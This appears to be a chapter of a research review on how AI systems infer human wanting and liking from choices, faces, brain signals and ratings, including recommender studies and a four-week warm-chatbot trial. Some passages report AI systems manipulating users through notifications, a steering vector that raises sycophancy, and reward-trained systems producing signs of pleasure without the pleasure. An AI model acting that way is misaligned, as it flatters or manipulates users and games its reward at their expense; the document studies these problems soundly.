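In *From Theory to Behaviour* (2020), Bonometti, Ringer and colleagues set out to measure "wanting" from behaviour, using records of 3.24 million people playing six games, including *Hitman Go* and *Life is Strange*. They recorded the length of each session, how much of it the player spent actively playing, how many actions the player took and how long the player had been away. They also included the time of day, the date and the region, because a teenager may play more in the holidays without finding the game any more attractive.

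A neural network then learned to predict each person's future play, such as how many sessions remained and whether they would give up the game, which required it to compress each player's history into a short list of numbers. The researchers interpret this list as representing the incentive salience the player attaches to the game. They use salience and engagement interchangeably because, they say, the two look the same in behaviour.

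Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*. Their network predicted the intensity of future play better than competing methods, and its internal numbers varied in some of the ways the theory of incentive salience predicts. They left out "liking" because it is hard to measure outside a laboratory.

That limit is sensible, since play records are a better guide to motivation than to pleasure. But the numbers combine everything that makes people come back, and someone who returns every night because they enjoy the game could have the same record as someone who can't stop. Berridge's "wanting" is more specific, a pull that can rise suddenly with a cue or a change of state. To test whether the network measures it, researchers could send reminders to randomly chosen players and check whether those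 the network scores highly respond more strongly than their enjoyment of the game would explain.

### Do people want what the algorithm chooses?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what Twitter's engagement algorithm selected with what users said about it. The study took place in February 2023 and included 806 users. For each user, it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting user actions such as replying, reposting or lingering. Users saw all the tweets in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

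| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users want to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so their behaviour suggests that they prefer its selection. But people say they prefer it only very slightly overall, and less when the tweets are political.

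The algorithm may still select tweets people enjoy. Its tweets made readers both angrier and happier, and readers didn't give one overall rating of pleasure. They did say which tweets they wanted to see, but that is closer to a considered preference than a measure of pleasure, since someone can find angry arguments thrilling and still want to see fewer of them.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's answers and kept the top ten. This selection contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The effect might differ with a larger pool of tweets, which could include more civil ones from political opponents.

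Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, did ask about enjoyment. First, 898 people rated how much they *actually* wanted to read various news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers used these ratings to train one program to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 posts about articles, and most then received a recommendation from one of the two programs. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings of it didn't come only from people keen to read it.

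For 2,504 people, the two programs would have recommended different articles. Their answers, on a scale of 1 to 7 except for the first row, were as follows:

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

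People chose the actual-preference articles more often and enjoyed them more, but they felt better off with the ideal-preference articles. In this experiment, then, choice was a fair guide to enjoyment. The ideal-preference program was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference program was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who reads the scandal and later wishes they had read about pensions still enjoyed the story but also cares about something else, so this isn't a case of "wanting" without "liking".

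Both programs used the same record of how people had reacted to the 42 posts. They made different recommendations because one had learned to predict people's answers about their actual preferences and the other their answers about their ideal preferences. Behaviour can therefore help a machine predict things other than behaviour, provided that enough people have first been asked about those things.

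### Recommenders in 2026

Most platforms still train their systems mainly on what people do. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a typical recommender gives each item a score, treated as its expected utility for the user, and shows the highest-scoring items. Because few people rate things, the system usually learns from purchases, searches and viewing time, often by predicting clicks. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* adds that such records overrepresent fast, emotional reactions.

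In newer systems, AI agents write a description of each user, but that description can still be judged against the user's behaviour. The grading scheme for *ClawRec* (2026), one such recommender, gives its top mark for preferences to a description that accurately captures what the observed behaviour supports. The scheme also rewards distinguishing lasting preferences from short-lived needs, so one evening's search for a plumber shouldn't be recorded as a lasting interest. But if Ben opened the feed most evenings for a year, describing him as a keen viewer of short videos would fit the evidence.

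Asking people what they expect to like can add a great deal to what an AI learns from their choices. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film-rating website that had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, a member predicted their rating and then rated the film at least a day later.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of a member's films in the right order |
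|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |
| Recommenders the researchers trained | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |

Adding the member's prediction to all the information the machines had reduced the average squared error by 26 per cent. The machines did best where they had plenty of data. For old films with many ratings, they matched or beat the members, and the trained recommenders' disadvantage in ordering films was small enough to be due to chance.

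In Kahneman's terms, the members' predicted utility was a better guide to their remembered utility than other people's ratings were. With five-minute dates, by contrast, someone else's report was the better guide. The results may differ because film enthusiasts already know a good deal about a film's director, actors and genre.

Some members may have given the rating they had predicted just to be consistent. But when members made predictions about films they had rated years earlier and forgotten seeing, their predictions correlated 0.67 with the old ratings, which the predictions couldn't have influenced, though a vague memory of the film might have helped. The larger problem is that members ignored 98.8 per cent of the website's requests for a prediction, so those who answered may have known their own tastes unusually well.

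Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried asking people about their preferences while they scrolled through YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, for example, their browser extension, Compass, suggests a preference for avoiding such clips. It then adds and removes videos to match the person's stated preferences. It also simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm learns those preferences.

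Fifteen people used either Compass or a version of it that acted only when they took the initiative. Over ten days, Compass users wanted to see 49 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the others hardly ever did.

In the other group, videos that participants wanted to see made up 20.3 per cent of their feeds and 21.0 per cent of their viewing time. On average, they watched these videos for hardly any longer than the rest, so an algorithm that learned only from viewing time could have learned little about which videos they wanted. With so few participants, this needs confirming in a larger study.

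### When the learner controls the cues

The company that runs the feed sends Ben the notification, and may also learn from what he does next.

Suppose a company's program decides when to notify Ben and earns a point whenever he opens the feed. It starts by sending notifications at random, finds that they raise his chance of opening the feed from 12 to 70 per cent, and from then on sends one every evening. Ben now scrolls on about 4.9 evenings a week instead of 0.8. A second program at the company, which chooses what to recommend to him, has only the recent record. It infers that he prefers the feed to books, but the first program's notifications created that preference.

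Real systems choose cues in this way. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a program that selects notifications for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In a randomised test against the existing system, the program increased the click rate on notifications by 1.577 per cent, the number of daily users by 0.181 per cent and the time people spent on the app by 0.148 per cent. These effects are small, and part of the improvement may come from telling people about videos they are glad to see. But the test shows that a company can change how much people use an app just by changing the cues.

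*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) describes a simulation in which what attracts an agent can differ from what benefits it. The agent moves around a grid looking for sources that meet needs such as safety and belonging. Sources vary in salience, which is how strongly they attract the agent, and in how quickly they meet the need. In one version, more salient sources meet needs faster. In the other, Lehman added sources of belonging that are very attractive but meet the need slowly, as a social media feed might for a lonely person. The agent goes to the most attractive source it knows and normally stays until the need is met, so it spends longer at slower sources. Anyone who ranked the sources by how long the agent stayed would put the worst one first. This result follows from how Lehman designed the simulation, so it can't show how common such sources are in real life.

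Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation by a machine as pushing someone into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. This fits Ben's case. He loses 2 units of enjoyment each time he picks the feed, so his average loss is 0.24 units an evening without notifications and 1.40 with them. But to calculate this we have to know that he enjoys the book more, and we can't learn that from his choices alone. A machine that took his choices at face value would conclude that the notifications were helping him do what he liked.

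Recommendations can affect later data even without notifications. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, a better recommender increased both viewing and people's reliance on recommendations. It also shifted viewing from a few hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles, as it would if it were matching people with films that suited them. But the more people rely on recommendations, the more their viewing record reflects what the system offered. Similarly, Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's algorithm influences whom people follow, so over time it also affects the list of recent tweets that the researchers compared it with.

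This feedback doesn't always narrow what people choose. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled online shopping and found that individuals bought a wider range of products, while overall sales became concentrated on fewer of them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), by contrast, modelled a system that promoted certain items aggressively and found that it made users prefer an ever narrower set. The first model tracks purchases and the second tracks preferences, and neither directly measures enjoyment.

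*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes people who deliberately change what they click to get a better feed, and tutorials that teach them how. Someone may skip a celebrity video they would enjoy because they don't want 20 more like it. Their choice depends partly on what they believe about the algorithm, so an AI that treats the skip as a simple sign of taste will underestimate how much they enjoy such videos.

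A company could check its inferences by withholding notifications on randomly chosen evenings. Ben would choose the feed only 12 per cent of the time on those evenings, which would show the company how much of his use depended on the notifications. The check would be harder to interpret if months of notifications had changed his tastes, so that he now found novels slow. His choices on evenings without notifications would then reflect his new tastes rather than his original ones.

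*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) studies this problem in a mathematical model where recommendations gradually change what people prefer. It gives conditions under which a system can work out someone's initial preferences from their reactions. It also gives a way to choose content that leaves those preferences roughly unchanged, provided the available content is varied enough. Both results depend on the model being right about how preferences change.

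## What does an AI learn about people from signs of feeling?

Suppose Ben's phone films his face while he scrolls through his feed. If he smiles at the videos, the AI has some evidence of enjoyment that it couldn't get from his choices. But his pupils may also widen before he opens the app, and the next day he may call the evening a waste. Signs of feeling can be evidence of different things depending on whether they come before, during or after the reward.

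*Reviewing Physiological Measures of Implicit Consumer Response to Food* (Viadel, Laguna and Tarrega, 2026) divides the pleasure of food in the same way. Wanting comes before the meal, liking during it, and fullness, comfort and other after-effects follow. The paper reviews 132 studies of how people's bodies and brains respond to food.

### Before the reward

When something catches people's attention, they look at it for longer, their pupils widen and they sweat slightly. These are signs of arousal, meaning how alert the body is. Viadel and colleagues think such changes probably reflect the body anticipating food and becoming alert to it, which would place them nearer to "wanting" than to "liking".

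Sweating and heart rate are poor measures of liking. In some studies people sweated more at foods they liked, and in others they sweated less. Viadel and colleagues tested ten foods that varied widely in how much people liked them and found no significant relationship between sweating and liking. Familiarity may matter more. In one study, children sweated more at foods they disliked and adolescents sweated less, possibly because the adolescents knew the foods better. Heart rate depends partly on chewing, so an AI that treated a fast pulse as a sign of pleasure would overestimate how much people like hard chewing gum.

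However, a measure that tracks liking poorly may also track "wanting" poorly. Pictures of food should act as cues for "wanting", yet in most studies they had little effect on sweating or heart rate. Fear also makes people alert, and people stare at car accidents, so arousal and gaze are better evidence of "wanting" when the person also does something to get the reward.

*Facial EMG Activity Is Associated with Hedonic Experiences but Not Nutritional Values* reports that when people looked at pictures of food, activity in the smile muscle rose with their ratings of both liking and wanting. Like ratings of food in photographs, a smile before eating may reflect only expected pleasure.

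Brain activity before a reward can help predict choices. In a 2007 experiment by Brian Knutson and his colleagues, activity in the nucleus accumbens while people looked at a product helped predict whether they would buy it. This activity is evidence of decision utility. The shoppers hadn't used the product yet, so the scan couldn't show whether they would enjoy it.

### The face during a meal

In *Facial EMG Correlates of Subjective Hedonic Responses During Food Consumption*, Sato, Minemoto and colleagues (2020) tested whether facial muscle activity reflects enjoyment of solid food. They gave 24 people 18 small pieces of jelly with different flavours and textures. The participants chewed each piece for five seconds, then tasted it for another five without chewing while electrodes recorded their facial muscle activity. Afterwards they rated how much they liked it and how much they wanted to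 eat it.

The more someone liked a piece of food, the less active their frown muscle was. Ratings of liking and wanting were hard to separate because their average correlation was 0.81. With the other ratings held constant, only liking was still related to frowning. This fits the idea that facial expressions during a meal most closely reflect "liking", but it isn't strong evidence, because a significant result for liking and a non-significant one for wanting don't prove that the two differ in how they relate to frowning. The wanting rating also may not have measured "wanting", since people gave it after they had tasted the food.

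Measurements of the smile muscle, heart rate and skin showed no link with any rating. In *Brow and Masticatory Muscle Activity Senses Subjective Hedonic Experiences during Food Consumption*, Sato, Ikegami and colleagues (2021) also point out that the original procedure kept people from chewing naturally.

Dislike seems to show more clearly on people's faces than liking. In *Differences in Hedonic Responses, Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions of Consumers*, software that classified facial expressions linked the least popular yogurt with disgust and the most popular one with surprise. "Happy" expressions didn't distinguish the yogurts, and an earlier study of orange juice found the same. An AI watching people eat might therefore identify the dish they like least more easily than the one they like most.

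### Why a human smile is weaker evidence than a rat's tongue

People may smile without pleasure or hide their disgust because they use their faces to communicate, whereas a rat tasting sugar has no reason to please the experimenter. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people regard as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of the 55 winners in the first study smiled this way, all of them while interacting with other people. In the second study, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

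People can also show less of a reaction when they are with others. Nath, Cannon and Philipp (2020), in *Facial electromyography and subjective liking data from 70 New Zealand participants*, describe recordings of people who looked at pictures of food and tasted chocolate, half of them alone and half with the researcher in the room. They made the recordings for a study that found that people's faces showed less disgust when a stranger was present. Someone who knows that a phone is filming them may react similarly.

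Barrett and colleagues also report an analysis of 47 studies with about 3,600 participants. The expected facial expression appeared in about 19 per cent of emotional episodes. Its average correlation with measures of the emotion was 0.32, so one accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The absence of a smile is therefore weak evidence that someone isn't happy. Researchers know less about how often an expression appears without the emotion, because most studies don't report it.

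These figures are for emotions such as anger, fear and happiness, not for the pleasure of a taste. It is easier for a machine to detect only whether a feeling is good or bad. Evidence also suggests that faces carry a good deal of information. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

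The two findings are compatible, since a pattern that holds across thousands of faces can still be unreliable for a single face. A film studio could average the reactions of a large audience, but a machine serving Ben has only Ben's reactions. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, such as a habit of smiling at cameras.

Training data can introduce another bias. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) points out that researchers have traditionally used posed faces. According to Barrett and colleagues, people asked to pose an emotion produce the expected expression much more reliably than people who are feeling it. A machine trained on posed faces would therefore learn mostly how people think feelings look.

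### Can a brain scan measure pleasure?

People can't easily fake their feelings in a brain scanner, but its measurements are hard to interpret. Kahneman took part in an experiment on whether attention changes the brain's response to pleasant and unpleasant tastes. The researchers suspected that someone who thinks about work while driving a sports car may get little pleasure from the car. They couldn't just ask people how they felt, because the question would draw attention to the feeling.

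In *Attentional Modulation of Brain Responses to Primary Appetitive and Aversive Stimuli*, Field, Buck and colleagues (2015) scanned volunteers while two tubes running through a dummy in their mouths delivered half a millilitre of strawberry juice or bitter quinine solution. Meanwhile the volunteers watched a series of letters. In the easy task they reported whether each letter matched a fixed target, and in the hard task whether it matched the letter shown three places earlier.

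In the 16 people with usable scans, the striatum responded to both juice and quinine, but less to both during the hard task. The hard task didn't significantly change the visual cortex's response to a flickering checkerboard, so it hadn't weakened all brain responses. Field and colleagues conclude that attention may influence experienced utility.

The scans are weaker evidence about pleasure than that conclusion suggests, because no brain region clearly distinguished juice from quinine, even though the volunteers rated the juice 3.24 on average and the quinine −3.24, on a scale from −5 to 5. The striatum may have responded to how striking a taste was, whether good or bad. Or some of its neurons may respond to pleasant tastes and others to unpleasant ones, too close together for the scanner to separate. An AI that judged pleasure by the size of the striatum's response might therefore mistake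 an unpleasant taste for a pleasant one.

The volunteers also rated the drinks only after the scan, giving each drink one rating instead of separate ratings for the easy and hard tasks. The experiment is good evidence that attention changes the brain's response to a taste, but we can't tell whether the juice was less pleasant when people were busy.

### Words, tone and later ratings

A person's voice and words can express feelings before, during or after an experience. "I can't wait" before a concert expresses a desire and perhaps a prediction, "this is wonderful" describes the present moment, and "that dragged on a bit" judges the concert afterwards. A program that scored all three only as positive or negative would mix predicted, instant and remembered utility. People also adapt their words to their audience, so a user may thank a chatbot for a useless answer.

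Ratings given after an experience measure remembered utility. They are less ambiguous than a raised pulse, but they have the faults shown in the cold-water and colonoscopy experiments.

| Signal | When it occurs | What it is best evidence of | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, pupil size, sweating | Before and during | Alertness, and possibly "wanting" | Fear, novelty, bright light |
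| Activity in the striatum | Before a purchase | Decision utility | Expected pleasure, price |
| Activity in the striatum | During a taste | How strong the reaction is, good or bad | Attention |
| Facial expression | During | "Liking", and dislike more clearly | Company, politeness, concentration |
| Tone of voice and words | At any time | Whichever feeling or judgement the person is expressing | Manners, the listener |
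| Rating | Afterwards | Remembered utility | The peak and the end, with little regard for length |

### Training on smiles

Some researchers have already used such signals to train or control AI systems. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches of cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. In a pilot study, seven viewers tended to look amused and contented at sketches they rated highly, and to look sad or frown in concentration at those they rated low. The researchers then filmed 28 people looking at 334 sketches. One neural network learned to predict their expressions from the program's internal description of each sketch, and a second learned to adjust that description to improve the predicted expressions.

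The system therefore optimised for more predicted amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration. It began to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. New viewers looked more amused and less sad, and other people who compared pairs of sketches preferred the new version 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times. This is good evidence that viewers' facial expressions carried useful information about preference. The researchers didn't measure how long the enjoyment lasted or whether people wanted to see more.

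Viewers' facial expressions were a noisy signal of a sketch's quality. One person smiled broadly at a scribble. Others smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures, or at their own faces on the webcam. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, so a sketch could score badly just because it came late.

In 2019, Jaques and other colleagues applied a similar idea to conversation, training chatbots on signs in users' replies such as positive sentiment, laughter and length. Laughter is closer to "liking" than length is, because a long reply may come from interest, confusion or an argument.

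*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) used an observer's facial reactions to judge how well a machine was doing a task. It translated the reactions into reward values, without asking the observer for deliberate feedback.

Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, have since built a chatbot that changes its explanation halfway through an answer. It uses a webcam to estimate from the user's face whether they are engaged, confused, frustrated or bored, and can then add an example, simplify the language or summarise. It chooses these changes to maximise a reward that is positive for the engaged state and negative for the other three. "Engaged" here means an emotional state inferred from the face, not recorded use of a product.

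Twenty people used Aura, the same language model without Aura, and GPT-4o to learn about unfamiliar concepts. Their ratings of their own understanding rose by 59 per cent of the possible improvement with Aura and by 41 per cent with the unmodified model. But their quiz scores were almost the same, at 89.3 per cent with Aura and 89.8 per cent with the unmodified model.

Quiz scores were near 90 per cent, which left little room for improvement. Aura's users also spent an average of 73 seconds with the chatbot instead of 100, and reaching the same score in less time is a benefit. The researchers didn't test whether people remembered the material later. A learner who frowns over a hard idea may be about to understand it, and simplifying the explanation then could remove the frown but harm the learning.

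### Training on brain signals

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for people who can't easily speak or type. It uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 AI-generated images and pressed a button to report whether they were satisfied. A program learned to predict their answers with 81 per cent accuracy from the two seconds of brain activity ending just before each button press.

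When the program detects dissatisfaction, the system rewrites the instructions and generates another image. It repeats this, up to a fixed limit, until the program predicts satisfaction. With GPT-4o's image generator, this raised the proportion of images that satisfied users from 65 to 92 per cent. The baseline was the first image, so some of the improvement may have come from having more attempts. The study measured immediate satisfaction with how well an image matched the request, and did not test whether people still liked the image the next day.

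Other systems use brain signals to train robots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) converted people's EEG responses to noticing an error into part of the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move an object around an obstacle. The arm performed about as well as one trained with a detailed reward designed by hand. But a person can notice a mistake without disliking it, for example if they find the robot's clumsiness funny.

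In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light to track changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. The recordings came from 21 people who watched or steered a simulated robot as it picked up a cube. An earlier project, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), proposed mapping such recordings to how well a robot performs.

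The robot learned faster when the researchers used the brain signal to adjust its estimates of how valuable each action was. Adding the signal directly to the reward made little or no difference. When the researchers corrupted the signal, the improvement shrank, which suggests the recordings contained useful information.

That information wasn't necessarily about what the participants felt or wanted. Santaniello and colleagues trained their program to predict how close each action was to the best one, and they acknowledge that this may differ from the participant's own judgement. A brain signal isn't automatically a measure of pleasure. What a program learns to read from it depends on its training labels, which described the robot's performance in this study and satisfaction with a picture in the EEG study.

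### From a moment to a total

Even a perfect reading of someone's pleasure at one moment wouldn't give the total utility of an experience. Suppose Ben has 20 minutes to spare. A funny clip would put him at +6 for half a minute and leave him at zero for the rest, while a chapter of his novel would keep him at +3 throughout. The totals are 3 and 60 point-minutes, but a system that chose by the highest peak would pick the clip.

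Averaging only over the time the item is on the screen would still let the clip win by 6 to 3. Jaques and colleagues averaged expressions over the time a person looked at each sketch, so two seconds of amusement could score as well as twenty. This was reasonable for comparing sketches, but a system that planned someone's evening this way would neglect duration much as the colonoscopy patients did. It might also undervalue the novel because Ben frowns in concentration when he reads.

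Later effects can reverse the order again. If the chapter keeps Ben up too late and he spends two hours the next morning at −1, he loses 120 point-minutes and the total falls from 60 to −60. The machine would learn this only if it kept measuring after he closed the book and worked out that the book had caused his bad morning.

### Producing the signs without the good

A system rewarded for signs of pleasure may also learn to produce those signs without the pleasure. Some people smiled when they saw themselves on the webcam, so a program rewarded for smiles might get more reward by showing users their own faces.

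This can happen even if the system doesn't influence the person. Suppose a program that reads satisfaction from EEG is right 81 per cent of the time for both good and bad images, and an image generator keeps producing images until the program accepts one. If only one image in ten is good, then out of 1,000 images it would accept 81 of the 100 good ones and 171 of the 900 bad ones. About two thirds of the accepted images would be bad, compared with 19 per cent if half the images were good. The same signal is therefore much less trustworthy when a system uses it to search through mostly poor options.

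Jaques and colleagues suggest that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express will be less likely to act against their interests. This is plausible as long as people's expressions reflect their interests, but a system that gets better at eliciting those expressions may also get better at finding cases where they don't. Using people's choices and statements as well as their facial expressions would make this harder, though a system could still learn to influence all three.

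One way to detect the problem is to keep a measure that the system isn't rewarded for. For this, Jaques and colleagues asked people which sketches they preferred, and Schuchert and Holz used a quiz.

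## Do wanting and liking come apart when people keep using a chatbot?

People often rate a chatbot after a single reply or a short conversation, and companies use these ratings in training. But someone who talks to the same chatbot for a month may enjoy it less as the novelty wears off, yet find it harder to give up. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this by setting how friendly a chatbot was and following its users for four weeks.

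### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

The easiest way to make a chatbot friendly is to instruct it to be friendly, but a user can then tell it to stop. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. At one of the middle layers, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector:

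new activations = old activations + λv,

where v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets its strength and direction. To find v, they used about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest. The other was formal and distant. Training then adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

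They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. This produced five versions of one chatbot, from the coldest at −1 to the warmest at 1, with the model unaltered at 0. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the replies steadily warmer as λ rose, and almost as coherent. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the steered model's warmth but strongly affected models only instructed to be warm or cold.

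However, the vector increased sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5. People may have preferred the warmer versions partly because they enjoyed being agreed with.

For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single session, and about 87 per cent of them answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, so comparisons between the groups are less reliable. Kirk and colleagues first released the paper in December 2025 and later revised it,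 with almost the same number of participants.

### What happened over four weeks

The next table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones in the four-week group. Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale unless the table gives another unit.

| Measure | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference |
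| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Choosing to say goodbye at the end | No reliable difference |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not reliable |

People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the others after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week increased by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues treat the ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was as a measure of liking, and the sadness as a measure of wanting, and they conclude that the two diverged.

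Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth. They found that warmth had been increasing and that a typical 2025 model matched λ = 0.28, so chatbots were moving towards the setting where appeal and attachment were highest.

Conversations about personal matters showed a similar pattern. At first, people found them more engaging than conversations about policy. That difference faded over time, while people's reliance on the chatbot grew. Giving the chatbot a memory made little difference to most results.

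### Did people want the chatbot more while liking it less?

Liking for the warmer versions fell only slightly. Their ratings dropped by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or almost 4 points. More than half of the narrowing in the gap therefore came from higher ratings of the colder versions. After 20 conversations, people still found the warmer versions more engaging, so someone who chose a warmer version then would still have been choosing the one people rated higher.

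The growth in wanting is also uncertain, because most of it came in the last week. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." In the first three weeks they were stopping for the weekend, but in the fourth the study was ending, so a person whose attachment hadn't changed could reasonably have given a higher answer. This doesn't explain the 6-point difference between warmer and colder versions, since the study ended for both groups. The evidence that warmth makes people sadder to stop is therefore better than the evidence that this sadness builds up with use.

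Attachment also deepens in healthy relationships as the early excitement fades. A couple married for ten years may excite each other less than they did at first but be much more upset at the thought of parting. Kirk and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a deepening relationship should also bring a growing sense of being understood. In their trial, that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. This is a good reply, but users of the warmer versions still felt better understood overall, and the trial lasted four weeks, which is a short time to judge a relationship.

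The researchers also estimated whether each person's liking and sadness had risen or fallen over the month, since averages can hide people who become dependent.

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23 per cent of people whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency. But the table also shows that liking and sadness tended to move together. Sadness rose for 77 per cent of those whose liking rose, but for only 56 per cent of those whose liking fell. If the two had been unrelated, about 28 per cent of people would have been in the "dependency" group, rather than 23 per cent.

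The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person fell into that group. Comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warmer version to those who discussed policy with a colder one, it was one more for every 11. People were assigned at random, so warmth and personal conversation probably caused these differences. However, the classification counts only the direction of each change, not its size. Someone who went from finding a warm chatbot delightful to finding it pleasant would belong to the group if the end of the study also made them a little sad.

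### Saying goodbye and coming back

Almost all of this evidence comes from ratings, and the human studies of food and drugs gave reasons to doubt that people can rate their wanting separately from the pleasure they expect. Sadness is an even weaker sign of the pull that Berridge calls "wanting", because people can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling any urge to book another. The number of conversations isn't good evidence of wanting either, because the researchers paid people to have them.

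Kirk and colleagues therefore added one test of behaviour. After the last task, they told participants that the servers would soon shut down, and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness at the end of the conversations than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

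People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but also quite often to the coldest, so the warmer and colder versions didn't differ reliably overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Politeness or curiosity could explain some goodbyes. A goodbye also shows that a person wanted to mark the ending, but not that they would have made an effort to have another conversation.

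Voluntary use after a study ends is closer to a test of "wanting". *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to talk to a companion chatbot every day with people who played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied had used the chatbot again, and only six were still using it. Of the 65 game players who replied, 40 had played again. This trial therefore gives no sign that a few weeks of conversation make ordinary people strongly want to continue.

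People who sought out a companion chatbot may be different. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 answered again, and 331 of them were still using chatbots. The users who didn't reply may have been more likely to have quit. Those who kept using chatbots may also have done so because they enjoyed them.

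### Did the conversations do people any good?

Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on either score compared with the colder ones. For emotional health, plausible effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small difference.

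People's feelings improved by 2.5 points more straight after talking to a warmer version than to a colder one, though this benefit shrank over the month. Their instant utility therefore rose a little, but the questionnaires showed no lasting gain. A few pleasant minutes still add to total utility, unless they replace something more enjoyable.

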